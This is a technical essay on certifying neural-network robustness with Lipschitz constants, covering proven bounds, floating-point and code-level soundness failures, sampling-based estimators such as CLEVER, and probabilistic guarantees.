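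Gram iteration can still give a bound that is too low if the computer rounds its results down. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoided this by computing in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for one large layer. Murray's later version uses ordinary double-precision arithmetic and adds a proven allowance for the rounding at each step. It takes 19.5 seconds for the same network, and its bounds agree with the exact ones to within 4 parts in 10¹¹.

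Results from optimisation solvers need a similar check. A semidefinite solver stops when its answer meets the matrix condition within a tolerance, so the condition may fail slightly. The issuer can adjust the answer a little and confirm the condition in exact arithmetic, because any multipliers that satisfy it prove a bound. A mixed-integer result is harder to confirm because it depends on every case the solver ruled out. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, warn that such solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

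### An error in a published theorem

The 2019 paper that introduced LipSDP presented three variants of the method, but its theorem was false for the most accurate one, LipSDP-Network. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved it in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, a paper mainly about using LipSDP during training.

As before, let u be the change in a unit's input and v the change in its output, so that v(u − v) is never negative. LipSDP-Network adds a similar term for each pair of units:

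(v₁ − v₂)((u₁ − u₂) − (v₁ − v₂))

This can be negative because the two units may be at different points on the activation curve, where the slopes differ. The difference between the two output changes then need not lie between zero and the difference between the two input changes.

Pauli and colleagues found a network with two tanh units that shows the consequence. With signs rearranged, it is

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

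which closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2. Its slope reaches about 0.93. Both units always receive the same change in input, so u₁ − u₂ = 0 and the pair term is −(v₁ − v₂)². The squared change in the network's output is (v₁ − v₂)². Adding twice the pair term to it, as LipSDP does, gives −(v₁ − v₂)², which is never positive. The condition for a valid bound therefore holds for every positive ρ, however small, and the method "proves" that this curve is almost flat. In fact, when x goes from −2 to −1, the first unit's output rises by 0.76 and the second's by 0.03.

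They traced the error to a lemma about the pair terms, which they also refuted with a counterexample using two ReLU units. If one unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1, twice the pair term is −3, although under the lemma it cannot be negative. (They print −2 by mistake, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Using one multiplier per unit removes the pair terms and repairs the theorem. *ECLipsE* (2024) builds on this version, known as LipSDP-Neuron, and also treats the coarser LipSDP-Layer as valid. An issuer who reports a bound from LipSDP therefore also has to establish which variant the software ran.

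One check that needs little computation is to search for steep slopes, since a single slope above the claimed bound refutes it. In the tanh example, almost any sampled slope would have refuted the bound. On a larger network, the same false lemma might produce a bound that exceeds every slope the search finds, so passing this test doesn't prove the theorem. Another check is to run the method on networks small enough to work out the constant by hand, which is how the error in the lemma became obvious. A machine-checked proof gives stronger evidence, because a proof assistant such as Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow from the stated axioms.

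### A bound that holds only at the centre

A slope computed at the checked point does not bound the slope elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a system has two parameters and the score g = 2 − w₁w₂, and the checked point is (1, 1). The margin there is 1 and the slope is 1.41, so dividing the margin by the slope gives a radius of 0.71. But the slope at any point equals that point's distance from the origin, so it increases away from the origin. The score reaches zero at (1.41, 1.41), which is only 0.59 from the checked point.

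Within a ball of radius r, the slope can reach 1.41 + r. The certificate therefore holds only if r(1.41 + r) is at most 1, which limits the radius to 0.52. The first calculation involved no rounding error or sampling, and someone might easily have called its constant "analytical".

To find this mistake, the issuer should check which quantities in the bound's formula change inside the region. In a ball of parameters, the weight matrices change. A change of length r can raise the spectral norm of any layer by up to r, so a product of norms computed at the centre is not a bound for the ball. In a ball of inputs, the weights are fixed but the sizes of the activations change.

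Murray needs a limit on those sizes and gets one from a measurement without making this mistake. The procedure runs the network at the checked input and records the size of each layer's output. It then adds to each size the declared radius times a Lipschitz bound for the layers up to that point, plus an allowance for rounding in the measurement. The recorded size applies only to the checked input, and the additions turn it into a limit that holds throughout the ball.

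### Proofs about real numbers and networks in floating point

Most proofs about neural networks treat every quantity as a real number, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation. Single precision, the usual format for the networks discussed here, keeps about seven decimal digits. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function.

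A loose upper bound does not always leave enough room to absorb such tiny errors. Murray tested the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes its bounds exactly, on three image classifiers that ran in single precision. For all three, a search found inputs that the certifier accepted although the network gave a different answer within the declared radius. These radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At the radii that Tobler and colleagues used, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among ordinary images found no failures.

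Those networks had a large margin for rounding only because nobody had tampered with them. Murray next added a million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer and chose output biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic the network hardly changes, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same because it doesn't depend on biases. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so small differences are rounded off before the cancellation. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and for 24 of these the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. After the same change, the search found 204 such false accepts for a classifier of clothing images and 370, or 7.9% of the accepted images, for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The search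 may have missed others.

Raising L cannot solve this, because the size of the jumps doesn't shrink with the distance between the inputs. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz bound for the real-number network and limits the rounding error separately. If m̂ is the margin that the deployed network computes at the checked input, then the new test accepts a radius r only if

m̂ − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the checked input, and E₂ bounds it at every input in the ball. The proof uses E₁ to bound the exact margin at the checked input, L to bound how much the exact margin can change between there and another point in the ball, and E₂ to bound the computed margin at that other point. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The test also proves that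 no number becomes too large for the format, because the error formulas don't hold after an overflow.

The new test rejected every known false certificate. It accepted 95.50% of the digit images, compared with 95.74% for the real-number test. On CIFAR-10 the drop was much larger, from 46.12% to 18.90%. Murray attributes this to the size of the inputs relative to the radius rather than to the size of the network, because a handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points. Using measurements from a double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. In half precision, a format with about three decimal digits, the test certified nothing. The theory also excludes activation functions such as tanh, whose floating-point versions add their own rounding.

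### When the deployed network runs differently

A proof about floating-point execution has to specify how the computer carries out the sums. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 1. Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's outputs in real arithmetic, even if the verifier itself uses floating point. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that one doesn't imply the other. For example, interval arithmetic with outward rounding always encloses the real sum, but it can miss a floating-point sum that the computer calculated in a different order.

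They then built networks to exploit the gap. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can give 0, while in real arithmetic it is 1. An attacker can use such a sum as a switch, so that the network behaves well when the sum is 1 and swaps its classes when it is 0. The switch doesn't depend on the input, so searching over inputs on a machine where the sum is 1 would not reveal it. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable to attacks that detect the precision or the order of operations.

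These experiments show that the attack is possible but don't estimate how often ordinary networks fail. The attacker has to control the weights and know something about the deployment environment. An issuer who trained the network is therefore at less risk than one who downloaded it. Murray found no false accepts in the untampered classifiers at practical radii, which supports this. But an issuer certifying someone else's network can't assume that nobody has tampered with the weights.

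If the order of operations is fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows the same order gives a range that contains the deployed network's result. Murray's approach covers more environments because its error bound for each matrix product holds for any order of addition, but the machine-checked version of the proof fixes one order. The bound also assumes standard rounding rules, which some software doesn't follow. Murray ran the networks outside TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because TensorFlow's single-precision code replaces the smallest numbers with zero. An appendix extends the theory to that case, but without a machine-checked proof. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, since it can keep the rounding error within a known limit.

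The issuer needs to know which number format, library and hardware the network will use, and to repeat the check when any of them changes.

### When the code does not implement the theorem

Leino and colleagues wrote a certifier for classifiers trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. It uses the usual test, that the margin must exceed L times the radius. Tobler and colleagues examined the program and found three ways to make it accept unsafe results, in addition to its use of power iteration.

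The first flaw was a bug in the calculation of L. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's function unchanged, but the program began to report a constant that was far too small. At radius 1.58 it reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and safe, yet they found successful attacks on 8,682 of the 10,000. The second flaw made the program accept, at every radius, any output whose scores were all equal, although such an output has no margin. An attacker could search for an input that made every score zero. The third flaw was due to rounding, which could turn the constant into 0 for networks with very small weights.

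They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler tries to prove that the code meets a written specification. Their specification defines the network and robustness, and Dafny checks that the program accepts an output only if it is robust by that definition. The proof covers the norm calculations, the product and the final comparison. The program uses exact fractions throughout.

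This rules out all three flaws, but the guarantee still rests on other assumptions. The specification describes a network without biases that runs in exact arithmetic, so Murray's counterexamples fall outside it. Someone also has to confirm that the matrices given to the certifier are those of the deployed network. Dafny, the compiler and the computer must also work correctly.

Murray's newer certifier covers floating-point networks, but its code is less thoroughly checked. The theory has been checked in Rocq, given some standard axioms about spectral norms, but the program is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Murray audited it and confirmed that its real-number part reproduced the Dafny certifier's outputs on three networks. The Dafny certifier's code is verified but covers only an idealised network, so an issuer choosing between the two has to weigh stronger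 assurance about the code against a more realistic model of the network.

### What "unconditional" can mean

Every check so far has uncovered a further premise, and some of those premises concern physical machines, so it is unclear whether any guarantee about a running system can be unconditional. Computer scientists argued over this in the late 1980s, after the philosopher James Fetzer published an attack on program verification, the practice of proving programs correct.

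In a 1988 article, Fetzer distinguished absolute from relative verification. Absolute verification is conclusive, and it applies to abstract objects such as algorithms, whose properties follow by deduction. A running program is a physical process, and one can learn how it behaves only from experience. It therefore allows only relative verification, which is never conclusive. Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee a program's performance even in principle. On this view, one can absolutely verify a theorem that a certain function has L ≤ 8, but not a claim about a robot that uses the function.

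Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers (1989) replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held. They wrote that researchers were careful about the limits of proof in the technical literature. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, did hold that position. Hoare had written that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the mistake was to pursue it in the belief that it could guarantee performance.

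Other critics accepted that verification is about physical computers but thought the gap between the mathematics and the machine less serious. Barwise (1989) reviewed their arguments in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Bevier, Smith and Young held that the gap is small if the model is detailed enough to include the logic gates, and they regarded verification as a science that makes accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell thought that a proof gives evidence that a program will run correctly by ruling out certain kinds of error. In their view, the claim that it will run correctly could be disproved for certain but never confirmed for certain.

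Barwise traced the problem to confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents, which he called the "Fallacy of Identification". We can apply a theorem about the model to the machine only as far as the model fits the machine. This is true of all applied mathematics, and computers are unusually easy to model because people design them. Barwise's reply seems right as far as it goes, since Fetzer's argument limits what a proof can establish but gives no special reason to distrust proofs about programs.

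A Lipschitz certificate called "unconditional" needs to state the model (which function the theorem is about), the domain (which inputs or parameters it holds for), and the arithmetic (how the computer evaluates the function). Without these, a reader can't tell whether "L ≤ 8" applies to real numbers or single precision, or to one point or the whole ball.

A proven bound has premises too, but it can still be better than an estimated constant because its premises can be settled by proof or inspection. An issuer can replace the assumption of exact arithmetic with a proof about rounding, as Murray did, and the assumption that the code is right with a proof about the code, as Tobler and colleagues did. Other premises can be inspected: whether the weights in the file are those on the device, which variant of LipSDP ran, or what number format the hardware uses. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical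 problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes the same point about verified software: every assumption needs attention, though not always a formal proof.

A proven bound depends on assumptions about the code, the arithmetic and the machine. An estimated constant depends on these too, and also on the assumption that no slope in the region exceeds the chosen value. More samples can disprove that assumption but cannot prove it. If it were proven, the estimate would become a proven bound.

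Further proof or inspection can't fully settle whether the model fits the world. A controller's equations may leave out friction, or a camera may change its images in ways that no ball around an input describes. A proof can allow for a stated amount of misfit. Preciado proves that a stability certificate still holds if the errors in the model's equations and in their derivatives stay below certain limits, but doesn't claim that finite data alone can establish those limits. They have to come from knowledge of the physical system, and a proven Lipschitz constant depends on that knowledge just as an estimated one does.

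## Estimating the constant from samples

An issuer who can't prove a useful upper bound on L can measure slopes instead. The network may be so large that every computationally feasible proof gives a negligible safe radius, or the system may be a machine with unknown equations. Measuring slopes requires only running the system, or computing its gradient, at chosen points. But a certificate requires the steepest slope in the whole region, which a finite sample almost certainly misses.

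### From sampled slopes to an estimate

The simplest estimator draws random pairs of points, divides the change in output by the distance between the points, and keeps the largest result. If the software can compute gradients, the issuer can instead draw single points and keep the largest gradient norm. If the radius limits the largest change in any input coordinate, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

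For f(x) = x² with x between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The slope between x and y is x + y, and the gradient at x is 2x. On average, the largest of 100 random slopes is 1.88 and the largest of 100 random gradients is 1.98. More samples bring both estimates closer to 2, but neither can exceed it.

Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, tried to correct this shortfall by extrapolating. They take the largest slope in a batch, repeat this for many batches, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. Under this distribution, a batch maximum is at most w with probability

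exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β), for w below γ.

Here α sets the spread, β sets the shape, and the location parameter γ is the upper limit of the batch maxima. The fitted γ is the estimate of L. In the example, a fraction s²/2 of all slopes lie within s of 2, so the maximum of a batch of 100 is at most w with probability close to exp(−50(2 − w)²). This is a reverse Weibull distribution with γ = 2 and β = 2. A good fit would therefore recover the true constant, even though no sampled slope reached it.

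The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If batch maxima, suitably rescaled, converge to a limiting distribution as the batches grow, that distribution belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper bound. But a finite L doesn't guarantee this family, because the rescaled maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to a Gumbel distribution if values near its upper bound are rare enough.

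*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests drawing the batches from a stored dataset of a system's past behaviour. A fixed dataset contains finitely many slopes, so the largest possible resampled maximum is the steepest slope in the dataset. If the fitted γ is larger than that slope, the excess comes from the assumed curve, not from new data.

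*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) estimates L without assuming a family of distributions for the slopes. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each sampled slope and averages the bumps into a density curve. The estimate of L is the largest value at which the curve is still above a threshold. Because each bump has some width, the estimate can exceed every sampled slope.

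How far the estimate exceeds the measured slopes depends on the user's settings. Suppose there are 1,000 slopes, the bumps are normal curves of width 0.1, and the steepest slope lies well apart from the rest. The estimate is then 0.17 above the steepest slope with a threshold of 0.001, and 0.27 above it with a threshold of 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.01, the steepest slope's own bump is too low to count, so the estimate falls below a slope the issuer has measured. Chakrabarty and colleagues also assume that the region spanned by the data contains a slope as steep as any outside it. This holds for 1.5 sin(q) if the data lie on both sides of zero, where the function is steepest, but nobody can check it from the data when the function is unknown.

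The last common estimator multiplies the largest sampled slope by a safety factor such as 2 or 5. These factors are large enough if that slope is at least a half or a fifth of the true constant, respectively. Chakrabarty and colleagues reject Strongin's long-standing method of overestimating L as "provably unreliable".

### CLEVER

In 2018, Weng and colleagues adapted extreme-value estimation to large image classifiers and called the result CLEVER. It samples gradients rather than slopes between pairs. For one image and one rival class, it works as follows:

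1. Define g as the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the length of g's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its location parameter as L.
5. Report the margin divided by L, or 5 if that is smaller.

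A batch for Inception-v3, a large classifier, took 8.9 seconds on one graphics card of the time, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score.

They compared the scores with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that switches the classifier's output to a rival class. A valid radius must be smaller than any change that does this. The table gives average Euclidean distances for randomly chosen rival classes. CIFAR means CIFAR-10, and the last two classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

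| Classifier | Attack | CLEVER | Wood and Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.83 | 1.43 | 8.10 |
| MNIST, 7-layer convolutional | 2.01 | 1.23 | 9.62 |
| CIFAR, one hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.60 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR, 7-layer convolutional | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.50 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 0.47 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | not tested |

Slopes between pairs of sampled points gave radii several times larger than changes that fooled the classifier. CLEVER did much better, but averaging its scores hides failures. For the one-hidden-layer CIFAR network, with the runner-up as the rival class, the average score was 0.60, but attacks needed an average change of only 0.26. The average score exceeded the average attack size in 5 of 33 Euclidean comparisons across all the networks and kinds of rival.

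The score exceeded the size of the change found by the attack on 15 to 25% of the images given to Inception-v3, depending on the rival, and on at most 4% of those given to the two other ImageNet classifiers. It never did so on these three classifiers when changes were measured by their largest coordinate. Weng and colleagues considered the score accurate for most images and noted that the excesses on Inception-v3 were fairly small. That may be good enough for comparing classifiers, but a score that exceeds the attack's change is invalid as a certificate, because a successful attack lies inside the declared radius. The true share of invalid scores may be higher, since the attack doesn't always find the smallest successful change.

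Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a fitted curve if the data differ from it by more than chance would explain. At least 93% of the fits passed for every network and kind of rival. But each curve was fitted to the same maxima used to test it, which makes rejection less likely. The test also can't check the curve between the largest observed maximum and the ceiling, where there are no data.

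A theorem in the same paper also counts against the fit: the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. The same holds for deeper ReLU networks, because they are also piecewise linear. As the batches grow, the maximum is then almost always the largest of these values, and no rescaling makes its distribution converge to a reverse Weibull. Maxima from a network with very many pieces may still resemble a reverse Weibull distribution, but the limit theorem for maxima no longer supports the extrapolation.

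### The gradient-masking dispute

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER doesn't give the lower bound on the safe radius that security requires, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile classifier. The classifier works almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the rounded value changes. Random samples almost never land on a jump, so CLEVER treats the classifier as constant and gives it the best possible score.

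CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps cover a billionth of a one-dimensional input range, there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them, although the slope on a ramp is a billion times that of the original classifier. Goodfellow also argued that ordinary rounding can have a similar effect, for example when a sigmoid unit is so close to its limit that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER can't detect such failures, so a good score could mean either that the classifier is robust or that the estimate has failed.

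Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They pointed out that CLEVER uses the scores before softmax, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. They also said that CLEVER is a tool for designers who can see the whole network. Such a designer knows about the staircase and can compute the gradient as if it passed its input through unchanged.

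They tested this on a 121-layer classifier with 100 ImageNet images. For randomly chosen rival classes, the average score was 0.36 without masking, 0.26 with images first reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.28 with images first compressed as JPEGs. Masking no longer raised the score, and they concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

The reply handles a staircase that the user knows about, but Goodfellow had already suggested that such a user could remove it. The reply doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed. The corrected score describes the slopes of the network behind the staircase, but the deployed system still includes the staircase. That system has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the m/L theorem doesn't apply to it.

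The same paper introduced a second-order version of CLEVER, for networks with smooth activation functions. Its radius depends on the gradient at the image, which the software computes, and on a, the greatest curvature in the ball. If b is the length of that gradient, the safe radius is

(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a.

This is also a theorem, but CLEVER estimates the maximum curvature, *a*, by sampling, so the certificate depends on that estimate instead of an estimate of the maximum slope.

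### Samples bound the constant only from below

Every sampled slope is by definition a proven lower bound on L, but no formula the issuer applies to a finite set of samples proves an upper bound.

Suppose an issuer samples a score at 1,000 points between 0 and 1 and finds that it is 0.5 at all of them. The points divide the interval into at most 1,001 gaps, so at least one gap is 1/1,001 wide or more. Within a stretch of that gap exactly 1/1,001 wide, the score could fall in a straight line from 0.5 to −0.5, which is unsafe, and rise in a straight line back to 0.5 without changing any of the samples. Each line covers a change of 1 over a distance of 1/2,002, so its slope has magnitude 2,002.

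The issuer gets the same data from both functions, so any estimator returns the same number for both, even though one has L = 0 and the other has L = 2,002. A tent of height 1,000 would have a slope of about 2 million, so no safety factor covers every case. Sampling gradients doesn't help, because a slightly narrower tent leaves both the values and the gradients at the samples unchanged.

The argument places the tent after the samples are chosen, but random samples can also miss the tent in a function fixed in advance. If the tent is 1/1,001 wide, 1,000 random points all miss it about 37% of the time. If it is a millionth wide, they miss it 99.9% of the time. For any number of samples, there are functions on which the estimate is nearly certain to be too low.

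Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states the same limit for simulations with random noise, where one cannot estimate an upper bound on L unless every point has been sampled. Despite the title, the paper constructs a lower confidence bound, a number that is below L with probability at least 1 − α, and proves that it converges to L as the samples accumulate. Keslin adds that with a large α, the number will exceed L more often and so is an upper bound "in some sense". But the theorem gives no minimum probability that the number is at least L, which a certificate needs.

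A bound on how fast the slope changes would limit how steep the function could be between samples, as second-derivative bounds do within a box. But the issuer has to prove that bound, because samples can also miss a narrow peak in the curvature.

This limit applies to an issuer who only samples. An issuer with access to the weights can avoid it by computing a sound bound from them. If the network contains the tent, its weights must be large enough to produce a slope of 2,002, so any sound bound computed from them will be at least that high.

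A constant computed from the weights, without sampling, can still be only an estimate. Luo and colleagues describe an approximation by Virmaux and Scaman that divides the product of the layer norms by π for each pair of neighbouring layers, which makes the constant 97 times smaller for a five-layer network. It is an estimate because the derivation treats the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most as random and independent, and Luo and colleagues note that in real networks they aren't.

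### The effect of dimension

The tent is an extreme case, but sampled slopes can also be far too low for a simple function with many inputs. Let f be a linear function of d parameters. Its gradient is the same everywhere and has length L. A probe that moves the parameters in some direction measures a slope of L times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient.

A random probe in d dimensions typically measures about 1/√d of the true slope, because the measured slope is scaled by the cosine of the angle between the probe and the gradient. If we choose axes so that the first lies along the gradient, this cosine is the first coordinate of the probe's direction, taken as a vector of length 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so the cosine's typical size is 1/√d.

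In Scrivens's experiment on the language model GPT-2, d = 147,456, so √d is 384 and a typical probe gives an estimate of 0.26% of L. Repeating the probe helps little. For large d, the cosine times √d follows a standard normal distribution almost exactly, and the largest absolute value among 100 draws is typically about 2.7. The best of 100 probes therefore gives an estimate of about 2.7/384, or 0.7%, of L.

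Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of 5 raises it to 3.5% of L, so the declared radius is still about 28 times too large. Reaching L would take a factor of about 142. Even with a million probes, the largest slope found would be only about 1.3% of L, and finding half of the true slope by chance would take more than 10^8,000 probes.

This calculation is for a linear function with one output and directions chosen uniformly at random. A real system can differ in several ways:

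- With many outputs, different directions may produce different large effects. A typical probe then shows √(r/d) of the true constant, where r is the squared Frobenius norm of the slope matrix divided by its squared spectral norm. With r = 100, that is 2.6% at this dimension. If the function is equally steep in every direction, each probe shows all of L.
- The issuer may choose probes that resemble real changes, such as updates from training. These may line up with the gradient much better, but they leave the other directions in the ball unmeasured.
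- In a nonlinear function the gradient varies, and the steepest point may be somewhere the probes never reach. This makes the shortfall worse.

An issuer therefore cannot use the factor of 142 to correct the estimate for another system. The right factor depends on how the steepness is spread over directions and places, which the probes did not measure.

Gradient norms avoid the problem at a single point because the gradient combines the slopes in all d directions. For a linear function, the norm of one gradient equals L exactly, whatever the dimension. This probably explains much of the difference between CLEVER and the older method in the table. An MNIST image has 784 inputs and a CIFAR image has 3,072, so √d roughly doubles. The ratio of the older method's radius to CLEVER's also rose from MNIST to CIFAR, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2 for the four network designs that Weng and colleagues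 trained on both datasets. For the 7-layer networks, it rose from 7.8 to 17.

In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies next to the surface. If points are drawn uniformly, as Weng and colleagues describe, the chance that one falls within 99% of the radius from the center is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. CLEVER's samples for a CIFAR image therefore lie almost exactly 5 units from the image. The radius it returns may be 0.15, so none of the sampled gradients comes from the region that the certificate covers.

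Suppose the gradient norm peaks at L at the centre of the ball and drops by an amount proportional to the squared distance from the centre, reaching L/2 at the surface. The closest of 512,000 random points to the centre is typically 99.6% of the way to the surface, so the largest sampled gradient norm is about 50.4% of L. A Weibull fit would have to extrapolate the other half from samples that all lie in the outermost shell.

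### Premises that give an estimate a probability

Attaching a probability to an estimate can make it more useful if the issuer can explain what the probability refers to and why it is correct. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists extreme-value estimates of L among methods with statistical guarantees. It defines a statistical guarantee as one that puts a numerical error tolerance on a claim. A CLEVER score alone doesn't meet this definition because it is a single number with no stated error.

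Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, add an error to Wood and Zhang's method. They plan the movements of robots from learned models, and want an estimate that is at least L with a chosen probability ρ. After fitting the distribution, they run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and stop if it rejects the fit. Otherwise they use

γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ) · ξ,

where γ̂ is the fitted ceiling, ξ is its standard error, and Φ⁻¹(ρ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability ρ. If γ̂ is 10, ξ is 0.4 and ρ is 97.5%, the result is 10.8.

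The probability is correct only if the samples are independent draws from the region the certificate covers and the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. The test can reject that distribution but not confirm it. The batches must also be large, and Knuth and colleagues state that the probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples per batch.

The formula also assumes that the error in γ̂ is approximately normal. Standard theory supports this for a Weibull fit only if the shape β is greater than 2. In the x² example, β is exactly 2 for slopes and 1 for gradients, so the theory doesn't support the assumption even for that function.

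Their guarantee needs three Lipschitz constants at once, and they give its probability as at least ρ³, which is 92.7% when ρ is 97.5%. This is correct if the errors in the three estimates are independent. Without independence, the most one can claim is 1 − 3(1 − ρ), or 92.5%, so the difference here is small. Whether each 97.5% is correct is a much larger uncertainty. If the samples missed a narrow, tent-shaped spike in the function, the calculation would give the same figures, but they would all be wrong.

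### Randomness that the verifier controls

A maximum is difficult to estimate from samples because it can depend on a tiny part of the region. If a classifier's behavior changes on a billionth of its random inputs, its maximum slope may change enormously, but the probability of any given answer changes by at most a billionth. Some methods therefore use random sampling only to estimate probabilities, under a distribution that the verifier chooses.

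Randomised smoothing does this for classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class the original classifier picks most often. Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier picks class A when noise is added to x. Class A is certain to win if p(x) is above ½, or equivalently if Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is positive, so Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can serve as the score.

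The score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. A classifier with a flat boundary between A and everything else reaches this bound. If x is a distance t inside the boundary, then p(x) = Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the score is t/σ and its slope is 1/σ. The safe radius m/L is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where L is proven and only the margin m is estimated from samples.

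The verifier can bound p(x) without any assumption about the network, because each noisy trial either returns A or doesn't. Suppose all of 1,000 trials return A. If p(x) were below 0.9931, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. So with 99.9% confidence, the score is at least 2.46, and with σ = 0.5 the safe radius is 1.23. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise draws make the bound wrong, and more trials can reduce it. This guarantee covers the exact smoothed classifier, but the deployed system approximates that classifier's vote with a finite number of trials, so each answer also has a small chance of error.

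PT-LiRPA, a neural network verifier, tightens the proven ranges of the units' inputs using ranges estimated from random inputs to the network, which makes its soundness probabilistic.

A sampled range supports one statement without any assumption about the network. If the largest value among 1,000 random inputs is w, then with 99.996% confidence, at most 1% of inputs drawn from the same distribution have values above w. But to conclude that no input has a value above w, or above w by more than some amount, the verifier again needs an assumption about the part of the region it didn't sample.

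PROLIP, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, puts the probability into the property itself. They call a network f probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two inputs x and x′ drawn at random from a stated distribution,

P(‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

A small fraction ε of close pairs of inputs may break the bound k. The inputs come from a generative model, a second network that turns normally distributed random numbers into realistic inputs such as images of digits.

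PROLIP takes a box of these random numbers and computes a region that contains every input the generative model can produce from it. It then proves an upper bound on f's Lipschitz constant over that region. It also computes a lower bound on the probability of the box, which is simple because the numbers are independent and normal. With ten numbers, for example, the box where each lies between −3 and 3 has a probability of 97.3%. A search over many boxes can add up the probabilities of those where the proven constant is at most k.

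PROLIP never estimates a maximum from samples, so it can't miss a narrow tent inside a box it has analysed. But it doesn't prove that the generative model matches the inputs the network will receive. Even if the model does match them, an attacker can search for the pairs in the fraction ε, so the guarantee is suited to inputs that arise by chance.

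## Certificates for systems whose equations are unknown

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L can be proven only from weights or equations, and engineers may have neither for a physical plant, the machine or process that a controller acts on. They can start the plant in some state, apply an input and record the state it reaches. But any finite set of these records is consistent with arbitrarily large values of L, so bounding L also requires an assumption, from outside the data, about how the plant behaves between the recorded states.

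*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods in this field by what they assume. The scenario approach assumes nothing about smoothness. It requires independent random samples and shows, with a stated confidence, that a condition fails on at most a small fraction of the states. That fraction stays uncertified even if the system is deterministic. Lipschitz methods leave no such fraction, but they assume a bound on the Lipschitz constant.

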